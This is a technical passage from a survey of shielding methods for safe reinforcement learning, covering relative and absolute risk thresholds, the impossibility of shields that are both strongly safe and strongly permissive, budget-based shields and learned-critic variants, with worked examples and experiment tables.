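Shielding more than eight crossings had very little further effect. As in verification-guided shielding, the shield does not have to run everywhere, but here the designers used their knowledge of the warehouse to choose which crossings to shield and did not prove that the others were safe.

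The experiments show that the shield helps an agent learn, but they do not show how much freedom or safety a particular δ provides. The paper does not report its value of δ, compare different values, or compare the relative threshold with an absolute one.

### Iterative weakening

A shield can also keep the agent from making progress. When this happens, Jansen and colleagues lower δ by a small amount ε, which permits more actions, and restore the old value as soon as the agent makes progress again. This requires no new model checking because the action values are stored in a table and only the comparison changes.

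Lowering δ by the same amount loosens the shield more when δ is already small. Going from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the permitted risk from 2 to 2.5 times that of the safest action, but going from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it from 5 to 10 times. At 0 there is no limit on risk, so a long stall could switch the shield off unless the designer sets a minimum for δ. The paper does not mention such a minimum.

### How permitted risks add up

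*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three states in sequence. In each of the first two, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of an immediate violation. In the third, it faces an unavoidable 10% risk. The run limit ν, the highest violation probability accepted over the whole run, is 0.2.

In the first state, the harmless action has a value of 0.1, because the unavoidable risk is still to come. The risky action has a value of

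0.1 + 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.19.

With δ = 0.5, the shield compares 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.095 with 0.1 and allows the risky action. If the agent survives, it finds the same two values in the second state, and the shield allows the risky action again. An agent that takes both risks has a total violation probability of

1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

which is well above the run limit.

Taking only one of the optional risks would be acceptable, with a total of 0.19. But no δ produces this result, because any δ above about 0.526 blocks the risky action in both states and any lower δ allows it in both. An absolute threshold has the same problem here, since θ = 0.2 allows both risks and θ = 0.15 allows neither.

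This happens because each value is calculated as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, but the shield does not enforce that behaviour. At the next decision, the shield makes the same assumption again and ignores the risk the agent has already taken. With ten optional risks instead of two, every decision would still pass at δ = 0.5, but the total risk could reach 69%.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a similar case and accepts this consequence. According to the article, policies that account for past risks tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and they restrict an agent for risks it has already survived.

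A relative factor does imply some limit on the total. Each decision can raise the lowest achievable risk by a factor of at most 1/δ, averaged over the possible outcomes. After n decisions, the total violation probability is therefore at most

V_min(initial state) / δⁿ.

For the two decisions in the example, this gives 0.1 / 0.25 = 0.4. Guaranteeing the run limit of 0.2 would require a δ of at least 0.71, or at least 0.93 with ten such decisions. A δ of 0.93 permits only actions up to 7% riskier than the safest. The bound also requires values that cover the rest of the run. It fails for a 10-step horizon that moves with the agent, because new dangers come into range at every step.

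Even a single decision that the shield allows can exceed the run limit. If the safest first action has a risk of 0.2, a shield with δ = 0.5 also allows an action with a risk of 0.4. Heck and colleagues prove that for every δ strictly between 0 and 1 and every such run limit, there is an MDP in which the relative shield allows a choice that puts the run over the limit, however cautious the later choices are.

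Jansen and colleagues warn that an action's value holds only if later choices are optimal, and that a sequence of bad choices may cause a violation with high probability. As a stricter alternative, they suggest assuming the worst possible choices after each action and allowing the action only if the resulting probability of a violation stays below a fixed limit. In the three-state example with a limit of 0.2, the shield then blocks the risky first action, which has a value of 0.271, and allows the harmless one, which has a value of 0.19. In the second state, the shield also allows the risky action because its value is 0.19, so the agent may take one of the two risks and the total stays within the limit.

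However, this alternative can leave the agent without any permitted action. If one more state with an optional risk comes first, even the harmless action there has a worst-case value of 0.271. The shield then allows neither action, although the agent could still complete the run with a total risk of 0.1. Jansen and colleagues mention this problem and also note that such a shield may restrict the agent too much.

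### No risk beside a zero-risk action

The relative rule can also be far too strict. If the safest action has a value of 0, the condition becomes δ · value(a) ≤ 0, which only zero-risk actions satisfy when δ is positive. The shield would then block an action with a risk of one in a billion, even if the run limit were 0.2. Heck and colleagues prove that the relative shield can block actions in this way even when no policy could exceed the run limit, and their experiments confirm the effect on models with a zero-risk policy.

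The drawback is a detour like the one the zero-risk shield forced on the delivery drone. Wherever a zero-risk action exists, a relative shield would allow the same actions as the zero-risk shield for any positive δ. Iterative weakening doesn't help, because the allowed actions there stay the same until δ reaches 0, at which point the shield allows every action.

A tiny change in the model can determine whether the shield permits an action. If the safest action has a risk of 0.01, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits an alternative with a risk of 0.02. If an engineer then reduces the safest action's risk to 0, the shield blocks the alternative, even though its risk is still 0.02.

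Heck and colleagues also test an additive version, which limits the difference between the two values instead of their ratio. This version can permit an action with some risk even when a zero-risk action is available. Risks still accumulate, but more slowly in the worst case. With a margin m, n decisions add at most n · m to the lowest achievable risk. The thesis's restated rule also permits some risk when a zero-risk action is available, up to 1 − λ. A designer would have to set λ close to 1, for example 0.95 for a risk of 5%.

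### Comparing estimated values

For an undetermined cell, the shield has only an estimate of the value, and a ratio of two small estimates is unreliable. Suppose the safest action has a true risk of 0.001 and another has 0.002. With δ = 0.25, the second action should pass easily. An engineer simulates each action 1,000 times, following it with the safest known behaviour. There is about a 32% chance that the safest action's simulations contain no violations and the other's contain at least one. If the shield uses these observed frequencies, it estimates the safest action's risk as 0 and blocks the other action. The ghost model has the same weakness, because it gives a probability of 0 to any move the ghost was never observed making.

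Replacing the zero with an upper confidence bound creates the opposite error. A thousand clean runs bound the safest action's risk by 0.0046 at 99% confidence. With δ = 0.25, the shield would then allow other actions with a risk of up to 0.018, 18 times the safest action's true risk. Overestimating the safest action's risk loosens the relative rule's limit for all other actions, whereas overestimating a risk under an absolute threshold can only make the shield stricter.

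With interval bounds, a shield can be certain that an action satisfies the relative rule if

δ · upper bound(a) ≤ lowest lower bound of any action.

This test is sound but often impossible to pass. For example, the safest action might lead to the cell from the interval example, whose risk is between 0.021 and 0.105. At δ = 0.5, the left side is then 0.0525 and the right side is at most 0.021, so the action fails even when compared with itself. If the cell's lower bound is 0, which is common before refinement, the action fails for every positive δ. The relative rule then no longer guarantees that some action passes, which is its main advantage, unless the designer adds an exception for the action with the lowest upper bound.

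Estimation errors also accumulate along a run. If an agent crosses 20 undetermined cells and each adds an independent risk of 1%, the total risk is 18%. If the estimates are too low and the true risk is 2% per cell, the total is 33%. The shield would not detect the difference with either an absolute or a relative threshold, because it uses the same underestimated values for each decision.

An absolute threshold on the upper bound is therefore the better main rule for undetermined cells. It doesn't require comparing uncertain numbers, and its errors are on the cautious side. The shield still needs a relative comparison when no action passes the threshold and it has to pick the least dangerous one. Errors in the estimates matter less in that case, because a wrong choice adds only the difference between the chosen action's true risk and the lowest true risk available.

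## Why no shield can enforce a risk limit and allow every safe policy

In the three-state example, the relative rule allowed either both optional risks, which together exceeded the run limit, or neither. A shield that remembers earlier risks could allow exactly one. But Heck and colleagues prove that in some environments, even a shield with a complete memory and an exact model of the environment must either let some policies exceed the run limit ν or interfere with policies that would have stayed within it. They also build shields that always enforce the limit, and they measure how much freedom these shields leave the agent.

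### Strong safety and strong permissiveness

In the proof, the agent proposes a choice at each step, and the shield returns either that choice or a different one. The choice can be random, such as flying north with probability 0.7 and east with probability 0.3. The shield's only information about the agent's policy is the proposed choice and the history of the run, which lists the states visited, the actions taken and the earlier choices.

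Heck and colleagues state two requirements, for models in which at least one policy keeps to the run limit:

- Strong safety: under the shield, every policy has a violation probability of at most ν over the whole run.
- Strong permissiveness: if a policy has a violation probability of at most ν without a shield, the shield never changes its choices.

For ν = 0, the classical shield enforces the risk limit and allows every safe policy. It allows only actions that keep the risk at V_min, which is zero here. A policy with no risk over the whole run has no risk at any step it can reach, so the shield can check each step separately. For ν = 1, every policy is acceptable, so a shield that blocks nothing meets both requirements. For every ν in between, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state model in which no shield meets both.

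### The two-branch model

A run begins with a chance event that leads to a left or a right state with probability 0.5 each. In both states, the agent can take a safe action, which ends the run without harm, or a fatal one, which causes a violation. The run limit is 0.5. Without randomness, the agent has four policies:

| Action on the left | Action on the right | Violation probability | Within the limit? |
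|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | 0 | yes |
| fatal | safe | 0.5 | yes |
| safe | fatal | 0.5 | yes |
| fatal | fatal | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield meets both requirements, and the agent follows the policy that chooses the fatal action in both states. Strong safety requires the shield to change at least one of the two choices. If it changes the choice on the left, it does so having observed only that chance led left and that the agent proposes the fatal action. It would observe the same under the policy that is fatal on the left and safe on the right, so it would change that policy's choice on the left too. But that policy keeps to the limit, so strong permissiveness forbids the change. The same argument applies if the shield changes the choice on the right.

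For other limits, adding two outcomes to the chance event is enough. With ν = 0.1, for example, the run could fail immediately with probability 0.05, end safely with probability 0.85, and reach each of the two states with probability 0.05. A fatal action in one state then brings the total risk to 0.1, and fatal actions in both bring it to 0.15.

The missing information concerns a branch that the run did not take, so faster computers would not help. An engineer with a finished policy can obtain this information by computing the policy's violation probability in the model, but a learning agent's policy may have changed by the time the agent reaches the other branch. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by making the agent declare how much risk it will take in each branch.

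### Incurred risk

In the three-state example, a run can only continue to the next state or fail. If the agent does not randomise, a shield can decide correctly by adding up the risks taken so far, because there is no other branch to consider.

Heck and colleagues extend this bookkeeping to models with branches. A run's incurred risk measures how much riskier the choices so far have been than the safest ones:

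incurred risk = Σ Pr(history up to step k) · (value of choice k − V_min(state k)).

The sum covers every step so far, including the agent's proposed choice. The value of a choice is the average V_min of the states it can lead to. The probability in front accounts for the chance outcomes and random choices that led to this point, so a risk in an unlikely branch counts for little.

The sum of these terms over all branches of a run of limited length equals the policy's violation probability minus V_min of the initial state. The shield can observe only the terms along its own path. The two natural assumptions about the other terms are the best case and the worst case.

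### The optimistic and the pessimistic shield

The optimistic shield assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in all other branches. It allows a choice if

incurred risk ≤ ν − V_min(initial state).

Otherwise, the shield restricts the agent to the safest actions. It keeps the agent's relative probabilities for those actions, or picks among them at random if the agent gave them all zero probability.

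The pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in all other branches. It adds up incurred safety, which measures how far the choices so far have reduced the risk below the maximum. Each term is the probability of the history times the difference between V_max of the state and the average V_max after the choice. The shield allows a choice if

incurred safety ≥ V_max(initial state) − ν.

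Heck and colleagues apply both tests to the three-state example, with ν = 0.2. In the first state, the agent chooses the risky or the harmless action with probability 0.5 each. In the initial state, V_min is 0.1 and V_max is 0.271.

For the optimistic test, the two actions have values 0.19 and 0.1, which average 0.145. The incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. This is below the limit of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the shield allows the coin toss.

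In the pessimistic test, the worst continuation has a total risk of 0.271 after the risky action and 0.19 after the harmless one. The average is 0.2305, so the incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. This is less than the required 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the shield blocks the coin toss.

The next step of the example shows that both assumptions have drawbacks. Suppose that, under the optimistic shield, the agent takes the risky action in the second state regardless of the coin toss. The incurred risk rises to 0.0855 if the toss led to the risky action before, and to 0.09 if it led to the harmless one. Both are below 0.1, so the shield allows the second risk in both cases. The total violation probability is then 0.2305, which is over the limit because the shield let the agent use the same allowance in each of the two branches created by the toss. The pessimistic shield replaces the coin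 toss with the harmless action, which brings the incurred safety to 0.081, enough to allow any later choice.

In the two-branch model, the optimistic shield allows the fatal action in both branches, because each contributes an incurred risk of exactly 0.5, which is within the limit of 0.5. The total risk is therefore 1. The pessimistic shield allows only the safe actions and leaves the whole limit unused. Lowering the limit does not make the optimistic shield safer in the worst case. With a hundred equally likely branches and a limit of ν = 0.01, it would allow a fatal action in every branch.

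The optimistic shield is strongly permissive, because the terms on one path never exceed the sum over all branches, which is at most ν − V_min for a safe policy. It is only weakly safe, meaning that the choices along any single path always fit some policy that stays within the limit. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, meaning that it is guaranteed not to interfere only if no unsafe policy fits the agent's choices so far. The relative-risk shield guarantees neither weak safety nor weak permissiveness.

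### Saturated shields

Much of the freedom that the pessimistic shield withholds is harmless. In the two-branch model, a shield could allow the fatal action on the left and forbid it on the right, and the total risk would never exceed 0.5. It could also do the reverse, or split the limit by allowing the fatal action with a probability of at most p on the left and at most 1 − p on the right. The highest total is then

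0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5.

Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is strongly safe and allowing even one more policy would make it unsafe. The two-branch model has infinitely many saturated shields, one for each p, and none of them allows every policy that another allows. Someone has to decide how much risk the agent may take on each branch, and safety alone gives no reason to prefer the left to the right.

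Every saturated shield allows at least as much as the pessimistic one. The optimistic shield combines everything the saturated shields allow, which explains why it is unsafe. Saturated shields exist for every model and every limit, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for computing one.

### Building a shield from logged decisions

What engineers can compute is a sequence of safe shields that comes closer and closer to a saturated one. The input is a log of the agent's decisions, each consisting of a history and a choice:

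1. Start with the classical shield.
2. Take the next decision from the log and provisionally allow it, along with the choices that led up to it.
3. Compute the highest violation probability that any policy could reach under the enlarged shield.
4. Keep the addition if this probability is at most ν, and drop it otherwise.

The third step works backwards from the longest histories. After a history h that ends in state s, the worst case is the larger of V_min(s) and the highest value, over all choices d that the shield allows after h, of

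Σ d(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · worst case after h, d, a, s′.

The sum covers all actions a and next states s′. Where the log contains no further decisions, the shield permits only the safest actions, so the worst case is V_min.

Suppose the log for the two-branch model begins with the fatal action on the left. Allowing it brings the worst-case risk to 0.5, so the construction keeps it. Also allowing the fatal action on the right would bring the worst-case risk to 1, so the construction drops that action. If the log lists the two decisions in reverse order, the construction keeps the fatal action on the right and drops the one on the left.

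The order matters in larger models too, because useless risks early in the log can use up the limit before useful ones appear. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early entries through another shield. Whatever the order, the shield allows the same logged decisions as some saturated shield, so a decision that the construction has dropped can never become acceptable later.

### Why updates have to wait for the end of an episode

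The construction can also run while the agent is acting. The agent begins its first episode under the classical shield. After the episode, the construction goes through the choices the agent proposed and adds those that keep the worst case within ν. The enlarged shield applies in the next episode. The shield therefore blocks a new risk the first time the agent proposes it, even if the risk is acceptable.

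Updating the shield in the middle of the episode would avoid this block, but Heck and colleagues prove that this procedure is unsafe even though each version of the shield is safe on its own. In the two-branch model, suppose chance leads left and the agent proposes the fatal action. Adding this one permission to the classical shield gives a worst-case violation probability of 0.5, so the updated shield allows the action and the agent takes it. If chance had led right, the same calculation would have approved the fatal action there. An agent that proposes the fatal action in both states is therefore always allowed to take it, and its violation probability is 1.

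If the shield is updated within an episode, it assigns the risk limit after the outcome of the chance event is known, so each branch can receive the whole limit. If it is updated between episodes, the limit is divided before the chance event, and the shield for the next episode might permit the fatal action on the left and forbid it on the right. The guarantee then holds for each episode separately, so at ν = 0.2 a training run of 20,000 episodes could still contain about 4,000 violations.

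### Shields without memory

A logged decision applies only to the exact history in which it occurred. If the agent reaches the same state by another route, the construction has to learn the permission again. A memoryless shield bases its verdict only on the current state and the proposed choice, so a single permission applies to every visit to that state. The permission must therefore be acceptable on every visit, including those that follow earlier risks.

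*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) described similar objects before shields were introduced for reinforcement learning. It assigns each state a set of allowed actions such that the system meets its requirement whichever of them a controller picks. It gives each excluded action a penalty and looks for the assignment with the lowest total. This problem is NP-hard, and the paper solves it with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard optimisation technique. For controllers that do not randomise, a memoryless shield is essentially one of these assignments. The construction from logs avoids the optimisation by considering only choices that the agent has proposed, but it does not look for the best overall score.

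### How much the shields allow

Heck and colleagues compare the shields on four models. In one, the agent crosses a slippery 5×3 grid with a pit. Two model drone deliveries on grids of 13×8 and 21×15 squares, with obstacles and a zone where other drones fly. In the last, which models power management, the agent tries to serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. The smallest model has 15 states and the largest about 87,000.

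Each model has three agents. The greedy agent maximises reward and ignores safety, the timid agent was trained to prefer safe choices, and the random agent picks each action with equal probability. With three run limits per model, this makes 36 combinations. In every combination, some policy has a risk of zero.

For most shields, the researchers computed the exact violation probability of the shielded agent by model checking. For the optimistic and online shields, they used simulations of a million steps, repeated three times, with episodes of 50 steps. The offline shield, built from a log, also had a million steps of data. Permissiveness is the share of the agent's choices that the shield allows within the first 50 steps. The additive threshold shield limits how much risk a single choice may add. Each entry below gives the violation probability, then the permissiveness. The classical shield's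 violation probability is always 0.

| Model and agent (risk without a shield) | ν | Classical | Additive threshold | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy (0.479) | 0.01 | 77% | 0.479, ≈100% | 0.010, 79% | 0.010, 79% | 0.009, 79% |
| Power management, greedy (0.479) | 0.05 | 77% | 0.479, ≈100% | 0.047, 84% | 0.050, 85% | 0.044, 84% |
| Power management, greedy (0.479) | 0.2 | 77% | 0.479, ≈100% | 0.062, 87% | 0.097, 91% | 0.155, 92% |
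| Smaller drone, greedy (0.240) | 0.2 | 21% | 0.240, ≈100% | 0.160, 54% | 0.200, 66% | 0.054, 24% |
| Smaller drone, timid (0.014) | 0.2 | 55% | 0.014, ≈100% | 0.009, 81% | 0.011, 86% | 0.001, 64% |
| Smaller drone, random (0.962) | 0.2 | 72% | 0.052, 84% | 0.000, 72% | 0.000, 72% | 0.027, 81% |
| Larger drone, greedy (0.912) | 0.05 | 16% | 0.000, 16% | 0.050, 25% | 0.050, 26% | 0.000, 16% |
| Larger drone, greedy (0.912) | 0.2 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.197, 73% | 0.200, 74% | 0.000, 16% |

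In power management, the additive threshold shield had practically no effect on the greedy agent. The agent's risk stayed at 0.479 under all three limits, almost 48 times the strictest limit. Hardly any single choice added enough risk for the shield to block it, and the small risks accumulated. The constructed shields stayed within every limit and still allowed more than the classical shield. Overall, the additive threshold shield exceeded the run limit in 12 of the 36 combinations.

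In the larger drone model with ν = 0.2, the online shield allowed the greedy agent 73% of its choices at a risk of 0.197, compared with 16% under the classical shield. The additive threshold shield allowed more choices at a lower risk, 92% at 0.139. The constructed shields used almost the entire limit but allowed less, probably because they used it on risks that happened to appear early and added little freedom. An engineer with this one fixed agent and an exact model could compute the 0.139 in advance and safely choose the additive threshold shield. That figure doesn't guarantee safety for an agent that is still learning, since the same type of shield let the greedy agent reach a risk of 0.240 in the smaller drone model.

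The timid agent in the smaller drone model has a risk of 0.014 without any shield, far below the limit of 0.2. A strongly permissive shield would block none of its choices, but the offline shield blocked 14% of them and the online shield 19%. A million steps of logged decisions gave the random agent no additional permissions, presumably because it rarely repeats a history. The memoryless shield could apply each permission more widely and allowed 81% of the random agent's choices. But for the greedy agent in the larger drone model, the memoryless shield allowed no more than the classical one.

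The optimistic shield failed most clearly with the random agent in the larger drone model. It blocked almost nothing, and at ν = 0.01 the simulated risk was 0.785. The pessimistic shield was safe throughout but behaved almost exactly like the classical shield.

The simulated risks may be too low. In power management, the optimistic shield allowed practically every choice of the greedy agent, yet its simulated risk was about 0.165, compared with a computed risk of 0.479 for the same agent without a shield. This is probably because simulated runs end after 50 steps, while the exact calculation covers the whole run. If so, the online shield's simulated risk of 0.062 in the same model is probably too low as well. The online shield's guarantee does not depend on the simulation, and the offline shield's risk of 0.097 is unaffected because it was computed by model checking.

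The share of allowed choices also depends on the agent, not just the shield. In the larger drone model, the classical shield allows the greedy agent 16% of its choices, the random agent 76% and the timid agent 99%. The comparison also leaves out reward, so it does not show whether the additional choices helped the agents.

### Memory and data

The constructed shields must store histories. In the smaller drone model, the online shield needed 432 megabytes of extra memory, while the classical shield needed less than 2. In the larger model, the online shield needed only 99 megabytes, so model size is a poor guide to memory use. The number of different histories matters more. In power management, the offline shield needed 391 megabytes, while the memoryless version, which doesn't store histories, needed 27.

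The online shield processed between 700 and 1,800 decisions per second, including the simulation, and the classical shield between 2,200 and 2,900. The constructed shields are slower because they also allow mixtures of choices they have already accepted, and checking whether a new choice is such a mixture requires solving a small linear program. Longer episodes slow them further. In the smaller drone model, the rate fell from 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to 300 with 200-step episodes.

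In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps, or about 800 episodes. The greedy agent in the smaller drone model needed more. These are modest amounts of data, but even the largest model has only about a tenth as many states as the bouncing ball's coarser grid has cells.

### What cells with estimates would require

All these guarantees assume that the designers know the MDP exactly. Heck and colleagues expect that their framework can be extended to an abstraction that preserves only what matters for safety, but they leave this to future work. The impossibility result also holds for abstractions with transition intervals, because an exactly known MDP is the special case in which every interval has zero width. However, the constructed shields would need a new safety proof.

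Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield remains safe when it works on cells instead of concrete states, but under strict conditions. All states in a cell must have the same safety labels and the same available actions, and each action must have the same set of possible probabilities of leading to each cell from every state in the cell. An undetermined cell usually doesn't meet these conditions. In the cell [2, 3), for example, the sliding cart never falls from 2.5 but falls three times in four from 2.9.

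A designer could instead use an interval MDP. The backward calculation for the constructed shields would then use the worst probabilities within the intervals, and a proven upper bound in place of V_min. This would require a proof that the shield still limits the risk of every policy it allows, even if the concrete state changes between visits to the cell. The shield would also need a fallback action that achieves the upper bound from every state in the cell, because it relies on this action whenever it rejects a choice.

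An average over the cell is not such a bound. Suppose a run reaches the cart's cell with probability 0.5 and has no other risk, and the run limit is 0.1. With the average estimate of 0.2, the run's estimated risk is 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1, so the shield lets the agent enter. If the agent always enters at 2.9, the actual risk is 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.375. For the leftover cell [2.5, 2.625), the upper bound of 0.0625 limits the run's risk to about 0.031, wherever in that cell the agent enters.

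The pessimistic shield would need further changes, because its test depends on the probability of the observed history, which is a product with one factor per step. If each factor may be 5% too high, the product after 50 steps may be more than ten times too high, and the shield would treat the agent as safer than it has been. To remain safe, the shield would have to use the lowest possible probability for each history, which would make it even stricter.

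Even with sound bounds, the agent would lose some freedom. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield admits nearly optimal safe policies by assuming that each sequence of cells and actions can come from only one sequence of concrete states. This assumption usually fails in an undetermined cell, where many states share the same sequence. A policy might take a risky action only at the harmless end of the cell and stay well within the run limit, but a shield that observes only the cell cannot distinguish it from a policy that takes the same action at the dangerous end.

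## A risk budget carried along the run

A shield cannot both enforce a run limit and allow every safe policy, because it has no information about what the agent would have done in the branches the run did not take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) makes the agent declare this in advance. Each state carries a risk budget q, the highest violation probability allowed for the rest of the run. At the start, q equals the run limit ν. With every action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state.

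### The budget rule

Let d(a) be the probability with which the agent chooses action a, and q(s′) the budget it assigns to the next state s′. The shield accepts the choice if

Σ d(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′) ≤ q, with β(s′) ≤ q(s′) ≤ 1 for every s′.

The sum covers all actions and next states, so the average budget may not exceed q. The number β(s′) is a proved upper bound on V_min. It is 1 in an unsafe state, so the probability of an immediate violation counts in full against the budget.

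In the three-state example with ν = 0.2, the rule produces a result that no relative factor or absolute threshold could. If the agent takes the risky action in the first state, the budget q′ for the second must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q′ ≤ 0.2, so it is at most 0.111. The risky action there needs at least 0.19, so the shield rejects it. If the agent takes the harmless action first, it keeps the full 0.2, and the shield allows the risky action in the second state.

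The agent can use up the remaining budget. With a budget of 0.111 in the second state, it may still take the risky action with a probability of about 12%, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.2. The implementation uses such mixtures. The agent's neural network outputs two actions, and if the first is too risky for the budget but the second is not, the shield mixes them, giving the first as much weight as the budget permits.

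### Why the bound has to come from above

The bound β needs a property beyond being high enough. Suppose state A always leads to state B, and V_min is 0.05 in both. The bounds 0.05 for A and 0.08 for B are both correct, but an agent in A with a budget of 0.05 cannot give B the required 0.08, so it has no permitted choice. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore require an inductive upper bound, which satisfies

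min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · β(s′) ≤ β(s)

in every state that is not unsafe. At least one action is then affordable even when the agent has only the minimum budget. Any function between 0 and 1 that meets this condition and equals 1 in the unsafe states is automatically an upper bound on V_min, so an engineer who knows the transition probabilities can check a proposed β in one pass, whatever its origin.

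Ordinary value iteration does not produce such a bound, because its values rise towards V_min from below. It starts with 0 in every state that is not unsafe and repeatedly applies the recursion for V_min. Suppose a drone enters a courtyard with no exit, where every step carries a 0.1% chance of a crash. In the long run a crash is certain, so V_min is 1. Value iteration gives 0.001 after the first pass and 0.001999 after the second. A program that stops once a pass changes the value by less than 0.001 would stop there and report a risk of about 0.002. A drone with a risk budget of 0.05 would therefore be allowed into the courtyard. After 49 steps, its remaining budget would be too small to permit any choice, and it would still be inside.

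Interval iteration, the algorithm used in the paper's experiments, adds a second sequence that starts at 1 and falls towards V_min. The true value lies between the two sequences, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. The falling sequence can get stuck where the agent can circle safely forever, because a state with value 1 that leads back to itself keeps that value. Setting the values in the winning region of the safety game to 0 beforehand prevents this.

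### The safety theorem

The theorem states that if the shield accepts a policy that bases its choices on the current state and budget, that policy has a violation probability of at most ν. This holds even when the agent has barely begun to learn.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. Let w(n) be the probability of a violation within n steps, starting from a state with budget q. In a safe state w(0) is 0, and in an unsafe state both w(0) and the budget are 1, so w(0) never exceeds the budget. Assume that the same holds for the probability of a violation within n steps, wherever the run starts. The probability within n + 1 steps is the average of these probabilities over the next states, so it is at most the average of the next budgets, which the rule keeps at or below q. As n grows, w(n) approaches the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state, so that probability is also at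 most q, which equals ν at the start of the run.

A second theorem shows that if β equals V_min exactly, the best policy under the shield earns as much reward as the best safe policy without one. With a looser bound, the agent may lose some reward, but the loss disappears as β approaches V_min, provided that some policy stays strictly below the run limit. This is because a safe policy can declare, for each next state, its true violation probability from there. These probabilities average to its present risk, so they satisfy the rule.

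### Who may take the risk

In the two-branch model with a limit of 0.5, the agent has to choose a budget q₁ for the left state and q₂ for the right one such that

0.5 · q₁ + 0.5 · q₂ ≤ 0.5.

An agent that wants to take the fatal action on the left declares q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0. If the run randomly goes right, the shield rejects the fatal action, which needs a budget of 1. With q₁ = 0.7 and q₂ = 0.3, the agent may take the fatal action with probability up to 0.7 on the left and 0.3 on the right. A policy that always takes the fatal action would need a budget of 1 on each side. The average would then be 1, which breaks the rule before the run reaches either state.

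This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because Heck and colleagues proved it for shields that receive only the history and the proposed choice. Here the shield also receives the declared budgets, which already differ between a policy that is fatal only on the left and one that is fatal everywhere. Each way of dividing the budget corresponds to one of the saturated shields for this model, with p = q₁. A saturated shield fixes the division before the agent is introduced, whereas the budget rule lets the agent choose the division and change it between episodes.

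With this freedom, the agent has to learn where risk is worth taking as well as how to act, in a model where every state includes a continuous risk budget. If it declares the wrong budgets, the shield restricts it more than necessary. For example, if it plans to take the fatal action only on the left but declares 0.5 for each side, the shield lets it take that action only half of the time, even though the plan was safe. Before running a finished policy that declares no budgets under this shield, an engineer would have to compute the policy's violation probability from every state. In their later work on robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic to help choose the budgets.

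The shield itself needs little memory because it stores only β and the current budget, whereas the shields built from logged decisions had to store whole histories.

### Six tasks with known risks

The experiments run PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, under the shield and compare it with PPO without a shield and two methods that learn the safety limit from experience. PPO-Lagrangian subtracts a penalty for violations from the reward and adjusts the penalty's size during training. CPO restricts each policy update so that estimated violations stay within the limit.

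| Task | States | Run limit ν | Longest episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, versions 1 and 2 | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pacman with one ghost | about 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

The paper shows violation rates and rewards as learning curves and gives no table of final values. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in all six tasks. In the colour-bomb and bridge tasks, where it moves through a grid with bombs or lava, its reward reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. The agent learned slightly more slowly than unshielded PPO, and much more slowly in the bridge task, where the direct route leads past the lava and it had to find a detour. PPO-Lagrangian and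 CPO seemed to learn to stay within the limit but earned clearly less reward in every task.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that such strict limits slow down CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so they repeated the comparison with a limit of 0.5. CPO then came close to the best policy in media streaming and the first colour-bomb task, but took much longer than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge in either task. In the other grid tasks, neither method converged within a million steps.

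The comparison favours the shield, which receives the exact transition probabilities that matter for safety, while CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have to discover the dangers by trial and error. A comparison with another shield that has the same knowledge would test the budget itself better. The curves also add little to the theorem. A training run in media streaming has 625 episodes, so a limit of 0.001 permits less than one violation per run on average, and a policy with twice the permitted risk would look much the same. That task also hardly needs a budget, because a violation means choosing the fast download more than 20 times in 40 steps, and a classical shield could prevent that by blocking the twenty-first.

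### ProSh: a learned estimate in place of the proof

Computing β requires a model of the dangers, but *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not need one. It limits the expected cost of a run, where each unsafe step has a cost and a discount factor γ gives later costs less weight. In place of β it uses a critic, a neural network that learns to estimate the lowest expected cost still achievable after each action. To train the critic, the method lets the agent act for a while in some episodes and then hands over to a backup policy designed only to keep the cost low. The backup policy also takes over when the budget falls below the critic's estimate of the minimum.

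The budget limits an average over runs. In an example from the paper, the best safe policy takes an action that counts against the budget in half of the cases. Its average meets the limit of 0.5 exactly, although some single runs exceed it. Methods that hold every run to the limit, such as the competitor PPO-Saute, cannot find this policy.

The guarantee now depends on the critic. According to the short conference version, *ProSh* (Hamel-de le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026), the expected discounted cost is at most

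initial budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions. The experiments use γ = 0.995, which multiplies the error by 400. An error of 0.01 in a single state can therefore add 4 to the bound. If a step costs at most 1, no run can have a discounted cost above 200, so the bound is empty once Δ reaches 0.5, as it easily may early in training. Exploration weakens it further. By the formula in the longer version, replacing 1% of the actions with random ones can add another 134. Nobody can measure Δ during training either, since that would require the true minimum costs. The designer can start with a smaller budget to leave a margin, but has to guess how large it should be.

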